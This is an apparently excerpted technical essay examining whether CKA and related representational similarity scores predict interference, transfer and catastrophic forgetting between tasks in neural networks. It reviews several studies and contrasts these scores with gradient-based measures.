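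The 190 pairs are not independent, because each task belongs to 19 of them. Shuffling the task names rather than the individual pairs gives a fair estimate of chance. Tasks with similar inputs will probably have both higher scores and greater ablation overlap, so a score could look predictive just by detecting similar inputs. The evidence would be more convincing if the relation between score and overlap held among pairs that use exactly the same pictures, and if CKA predicted the overlap better than the covariance cosine, which keeps the units matched.

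The choice of tasks could also determine the result. The scores are expected to fail on pairs of tasks that use the same output units for unrelated answers, or separate units for the same pattern, so the set has to include such pairs. Twenty variations on one memory task would contain few of them.

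## Do the scores predict interference and forgetting?

Ablation removes part of a trained network, whereas interference mostly happens during training, when learning the letter task changes weights that the object task also depends on. The scores are computed from activations alone, so they can predict interference only if similar activations reliably go with a particular effect of training.

Researchers compute CKA for this purpose in two easily confused ways. A *between-task* score compares X, the object task's activations, with Y, the letter task's activations, in the same network at the same time. A *drift* score compares X with the object task's activations on the same pictures after the network has trained on letters. The drift score doesn't use the letter task's activations, and researchers can compute it only after that training. Predicting which old tasks are at risk therefore requires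 the between-task score, but much of the evidence is about drift.

### What a training step on one task does to the other

Suppose a layer passes its activations to the next layer through a table of weights W, which both tasks use. Let xᵢ be the layer's activations for picture i under the object cue, written as a column, and let yⱼ be its activations for picture j under the letter cue. Let eᵢ be the object task's error, meaning the gradient of its loss with respect to what the next layer receives, and let dⱼ be the letter task's error. The gradients of the two losses with respect to W are

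Gᵢ = xᵢeᵢ' and Hⱼ = yⱼdⱼ'

and their dot product is

⟨Gᵢ, Hⱼ⟩ = tr(eᵢxᵢ'yⱼdⱼ') = (xᵢ · yⱼ)(eᵢ · dⱼ).

One step of gradient descent on letter picture j subtracts ηHⱼ from W, where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the object loss on picture i changes by about −η(xᵢ · yⱼ)(eᵢ · dⱼ). The step therefore lowers that loss when (xᵢ · yⱼ)(eᵢ · dⱼ) is positive, raises it when the product is negative, and has almost no effect when it is 0.

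Linear CKA depends only on the two Gram matrices, XX' and YY'. Their entries are dot products within one task, such as xᵢ · xₖ and yᵢ · yₖ. These matrices don't determine the cross-task products xᵢ · yⱼ, because rotating Y changes those products but leaves YY' unchanged. Neither CKA nor the canonical correlation scores use the errors.

The covariance cosine comes closer. Its numerator, ||XY'||², sums (xᵢ · yⱼ)² over all pairs of pictures, so it includes the right products, but squaring them removes their signs. It also uses centred activations, whereas the gradients use the raw ones, including the constant offset from the cue. Raw ReLU activations are never negative, so their dot products can't be negative either, and whether a step on one task helps or harms the other depends entirely on the errors.

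### One score for help and harm

If Y = −X, CKA and every canonical correlation are 1, because reflecting the activity doesn't change these scores. But every xᵢ · yⱼ has the opposite sign from what it would have if Y = X.

A network with one hidden unit, one output and a single weight w between them shows the consequence. In the object task, two pictures give the hidden unit activations of 2 and −2, and the correct outputs are 1 and −1. The loss is half the squared error. With w = 0, both outputs are 0 and the object loss is 0.5 per picture. We then train on the letter task for one step, with a learning rate of 0.1 and the gradient averaged over the two pictures.

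| Letter activations | Correct letter outputs | CKA, SVCCA and PWCCA | Object loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −2 | 1, −1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| −2, 2 | 1, −1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2, −2 | −1, 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| −2, 2 | −1, 1 | 1 | 0.18 |

Training on one task may also have no effect on the other when their score is 1. If the two tasks produce the same pattern on separate units, every xᵢ · yⱼ is 0, so training these weights on letters does not affect the object task.

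A score of 0 also doesn't determine whether training on one task helps or harms the other. Suppose the object task carries f and the letter task carries g along one shared direction, which feeds one shared output. If the correct outputs are f and g, both tasks need a positive weight, so training on either helps the other. If the correct outputs are f and −g, the tasks need weights of opposite sign, so training on either undoes learning on the other.

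Forgetting usually starts from a network that has already learned the old task, so eᵢ is close to 0 and a small enough first step barely changes the old loss. The letter step still moves the object task's output on picture i by −η(xᵢ · yⱼ)dⱼ, and when the output was already right, any movement makes it worse. In the example, w = 0.5 solves the object task, and the scores are 1 for the letter tasks in both the first and second rows of the table. Training on the first letter task changes nothing, because its errors are also 0 at w = 0.5. A single step on the second lowers w to 0.1 and raises the object loss from 0 to 0.32.

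Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, analyze a network in which everything below the final layer stays frozen after the first task, so that only the final weights learn the second. The change in the output on an old picture is then a sum over the new pictures of each one's error times the dot product of its features with the old picture's features. If all these dot products are 0, the network forgets nothing. Similar features are therefore necessary for forgetting in this model, but they aren't sufficient, since training again on the same data does no harm. In line with this, Ramasesh and colleagues found that forgetting was worst when the two tasks were moderately similar. This result alone makes it doubtful that a similarity score would rise or fall steadily with interference.

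The frozen-feature model leaves out the lower layers, which also change in ordinary training. Each of them adds to the total a product computed from its own activations and errors, so a score that perfectly captured one layer's share would still miss the others.

### Drift scores and the layers that forget

Ramasesh and colleagues also ran the experiment that made CKA a common tool for studying forgetting. They split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two five-class tasks and trained three types of image network on one task and then the other. The tasks shared every layer except the last. They computed CKA between each layer's activations before and after training on the second task. The activations changed very little in layers near the input and a great deal in layers near the output.

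They then checked this by resetting a network's highest layers, after it had learned the second task, to their weights from after the first task. Accuracy on the first task rose considerably, and by more than when they reset the same number of layers from the bottom. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task barely affected how well the network learned it. The drift scores and the interventions point to the same layers, which is the best evidence in favour of drift scores.

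Ramasesh and colleagues tested two common remedies for forgetting. One penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task, and the other keeps mixing in old examples. Strengthening either one kept CKA in the higher layers closer to 1. But they point out that a different remedy, weight orthogonalisation, can tolerate arbitrarily large changes in those layers. So a low CKA score doesn't necessarily mean that the network has forgotten anything.

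*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) repeats the two-task experiment with linear probes. The researchers trained a probe on each block of layers to recognise the first task's classes, once before and once after the network learned the second task. The CKA values shown beside their results come from Ramasesh and colleagues' measurements.

| Network and block | CKA, before and after | Change in probe accuracy (percentage points) |
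|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 0 | 0.97 | +1.1 |
| ResNet, 1 | 0.93 | +1.3 |
| ResNet, 2 | 0.88 | −0.3 |
| ResNet, 3 | 0.78 | −1.1 |
| ResNet, 4 | 0.31 | −1.1 |
| ResNet, 5 | 0.22 | −5.7 |
| VGG, 0 | 0.95 | −1.1 |
| VGG, 1 | 0.93 | −1.1 |
| VGG, 2 | 0.85 | −2.9 |
| VGG, 3 | 0.66 | −6.1 |

Within each network, the blocks with lower CKA mostly lost more probe accuracy. However, CKA falls with every block, so ranking the blocks by depth gives the same order, and the agreement doesn't show that CKA adds anything beyond depth. The size of the change in CKA also matches the size of the accuracy loss poorly. A CKA of 0.31 went with a loss of 1.1 points in the ResNet, while a CKA of 0.66 went with a loss of 6.1 points in the VGG network.

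The paper's main objection is that CKA can't distinguish harmful changes from helpful ones. In the first two ResNet blocks, CKA fell below 1 while the probes improved by about one point on the old task. That gain is small, and the CKA values come from a different set of training runs, so I wouldn't put much weight on these two blocks. The objection holds anyway, because CKA measures only how much activity has changed.

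Probes also show less forgetting than the network's own accuracy does. The ResNet's accuracy on the first task fell from about 85 to 64 percent, but a newly trained probe on its last block still reached 80 percent. In a longer sequence of ten tasks, another ResNet's accuracy on the first task fell from 82 to 21 percent, while a new probe reached 65 percent. Most of the information about the first task was still in the network, but in a form that the old output weights could no longer use.

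*Probing Representation Forgetting* gives an extreme example, in which the units feeding an output layer are reordered. Accuracy collapses because the old output weights no longer match the units, but no information is lost. CKA ignores the order of the units, so the drift score would be 1, the same as if nothing had changed. That score is reasonable for a researcher who can retrain the output layer, but it wouldn't show whether learning letters had damaged the object task.

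### Activity that moves without forgetting, and the reverse

In *On robustness of generative representations against catastrophic forgetting*, Masarczyk, Deja and Trzcinski (2021) measured drift and accuracy over a sequence of five tasks. They compared ordinary classifiers with autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, and variational autoencoders, which also add a random element. After each task, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of the next-to-last layer, then froze that classifier. The three image collections were handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10.

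In the ordinary classifiers, CKA with the original activations fell abruptly when the next task began and then levelled off. By then, the frozen linear classifiers did no better than chance. With the clothing pictures, the first task's activations even became more like the original ones again during the last task. A stable or rising CKA score therefore doesn't show that performance is safe, because the damage may already have happened.

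The two kinds of autoencoder are more informative because the amount of drift didn't match the loss of accuracy in either. On digits and clothing, the variational autoencoder's activations changed considerably during the first two tasks, but the frozen classifiers kept working. On CIFAR-10, CKA for the plain autoencoder hardly changed, yet its frozen classifiers lost considerable accuracy.

Masarczyk and colleagues describe the classifiers' later activations as no longer valuable. Chance accuracy from a frozen classifier doesn't establish that, because a newly trained classifier might have recovered much of the loss, as the probes did in the ResNets. A frozen classifier is still the fairer stand-in for the network's own later layers, which aren't refitted to the old task either.

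### Drift compared with other predictors of forgetting

A good test of drift scores would compare them with other possible predictors of forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made such a comparison in *RL's Razor*, but did not include CKA. They wanted to explain why language models forget less after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers, than after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate answers from elsewhere.

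They compared the candidates on a small network trained to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise clothing. They then trained it further on digits alone, in hundreds of runs with different methods and settings, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. For each candidate, they fitted a quadratic curve and reported R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explained.

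The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and retrained networks, which measures how much the probabilities they assign to each answer differ. Its R² was 0.96 with digits as the inputs. The average change in activations had an R² of 0.52 or 0.55, depending on the distance measure, and measures of weight change had R² values from 0.34 to 0.58. In large language models, where the estimates were noisier, the KL divergence still had an R² of 0.71.

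Unlike CKA, distance between activations counts a rotation of the activations as a change, so these figures are only indirect evidence about CKA. They do suggest that changes in a network's activations predict forgetting less well than changes in its outputs, even when those outputs are measured on the *new* task.

Elsewhere in the paper, Shenfeld and colleagues used a relative of CKA to compare the activations of a three-billion-parameter language model before and after training on a new task. This measure counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both sets of activations. On random paragraphs from Wikipedia, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, at similar accuracy on the new task. Reinforcement learning, which changed the activations less, also caused less forgetting. But two values are too few to show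 how closely the measure follows forgetting from one training run to the next.

### Scores between tasks, and transfer

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* comes closer to the question of overlap between tasks. In its experiments, small transformers answered seven types of geometric question about 5,075 cities, such as how far apart two cities are or what angle three cities form. One network learned all seven tasks. Further training then introduced 100 invented cities through a single task, to test whether the network could use them in the other six.

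The results depended heavily on which task introduced the new cities. The network could use the cities in every other task if it learned them through questions about angles, but in none if it learned them through questions about distance. These differences correlated with CKA between networks that had each learned only one task. The paper describes CKA as partially predicting transfer in one place and weakly predicting it in another, and it stresses that the finding is only a correlation.

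A second experiment introduced the new cities through two tasks at once. When the pair included distance, the other tasks improved less than they did with the better of the two tasks alone. Of the tasks that a network could learn alone, distance had the lowest CKA with the others, so here a low score coincided with harm. However, all six harmful pairs include distance, so they are closer to one observation than to six. The pattern persisted in a network with about four times as many parameters, so a shortage of units probably doesn't explain it.

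We can't assume that CKA between tasks in the seven-task network would have predicted any of this. In networks trained on two or three tasks, the task chosen at the start of the question had a negligible effect on the activations for a city. If the same is true of the seven-task network, CKA between any two of its tasks would be close to 1, even though transfer ranged from none to a great deal. The paper describes it as puzzling that separately trained networks carry information about how the joint one will learn.

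Transfer was also asymmetric. When training one task on the new cities helped a second task, training the second often did little for the first. Linear CKA gives the same score for objects with letters as for letters with objects, so it can't predict transfer in both directions when they differ. The two versions of PWCCA differ only in which task's activity supplies the weights.

In one of the seven tasks, the network must decide whether two line segments cross. No network could learn this task alone, but networks could learn it alongside any one of the others. The networks trained only on this task had a CKA near 0 with those trained on the other tasks, as we'd expect since they had failed to learn. An engineer who grouped tasks for training by these scores would have trained this one alone, and the network would have failed to learn it.

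In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the advantage of knowing which tasks were related. Their networks counted properties of permutations, which are orderings of the numbers 1 to n. For example, one task was to count descents, the places where a smaller number follows a larger one, and a related task was to count the descents of the inverse permutation.

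They trained 48 transformers, each on one of 16 properties, with three random seeds per property. CKA averaged 0.138 for the eight related pairs of properties and 0.090 for the other 112. Shuffling the task labels would rarely produce a gap this large (p = 0.015). Both averages are low, and with 4,096 permutations and 256 units, the chance level could be as high as 0.06, depending on how evenly the activity spreads over its dimensions.

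Meng and colleagues matched the two networks' inputs using the transformation that linked the two properties, for example by giving one network a permutation and the other its inverse. For all eight pairs, CKA was higher than with identical inputs or the wrong transformation. So two related computations can look less alike than they are if the rows are matched by identical input. The same could happen with two tasks in one network, and we wouldn't know which rows to match without knowing how the tasks are related.

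The link between relatedness and CKA weakened when each network learned four properties. CKA averaged 0.29, 0.28, 0.27 and 0.36 when two networks' tasks had 0, 1, 2 and 4 related pairs, respectively. Only one of the twelve series behind these averages rose steadily with the number of related pairs.

Meng and colleagues did not test whether CKA predicted transfer, but their separate experiments on integers show that transfer can depend on having learned one particular task. A transformer that had learned eight tasks, including adding 1 to a number, reached 72 percent accuracy at subtracting 1 after training on only 20 examples. A transformer that had learned only the other seven tasks reached 17 percent. Leaving out a task also gave the network more practice on the other seven, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

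### Measures built from the training signal

The gradient derivation suggests a more direct approach: comparing the tasks' gradients. Averaging each task's gradient over its pictures and taking the cosine between the two averages gives a number between −1 and 1, which is positive when training on one task should help the other and negative when it should harm it. This doesn't require matched rows. Like the similarity scores, it takes only one measurement per task, but that measurement requires the correct answers as well as the inputs.

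*KPFlow* (Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) develops a much fuller version for recurrent networks. It splits the effect of a training step on the network's activity into three operations. First, the errors travel backwards through time. They then change the weights, which alters how the activity develops at each moment of every trial. Finally, these alterations travel forwards through time and add up.

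The first and last operations treat every trial separately. Only the middle one lets an error on one trial affect another. For a simple recurrent network, the influence of trial B at time s on trial A at time t depends on

k = u_A(t) · u_B(s) + r_A(t) · r_B(s),

where u stands for a trial's inputs and r for the outputs of the units. If the trials belong to different tasks, the second term is the product xᵢ · yⱼ from the derivation, with time added. The errors enter through the operation before it.

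When a network learns several tasks, the calculation divides into parts for each pair of tasks, which measure how far their training signals align or interfere. Hazelden and colleagues report that these measures indicate, within the first few training steps, which groups of tasks will come to have aligned activity. A between-task similarity score would have to work in the opposite direction, using similar activity to predict the effects of training.

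Any gradient-based measure of interference depends on when it is taken. When a network has finished learning two tasks together, the sum of their losses is at a minimum, so the two gradients add up to zero. Unless both are exactly zero, they point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1, however compatible the tasks are. Gradients are more informative early in training or when a new task arrives. Even then, they describe only one small step, and the errors change as the network learns.

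We could compare CKA and the gradient cosine directly by training 20 copies of a 20-task network, each on a different task, and recording how the loss changes on the other 19 tasks. This would give 380 results, one for each direction of each pair, and the sign of each would show whether training helped or hurt the other task. We could then test how well the two scores, both measured before training, predict these changes in loss. After a few steps, the gradient cosine should predict them clearly better, because it is nearly the same quantity as the change in loss. After thousands of steps it may have lost that advantage, and a between-task score such as CKA would be worth using if it still predicted the changes then.
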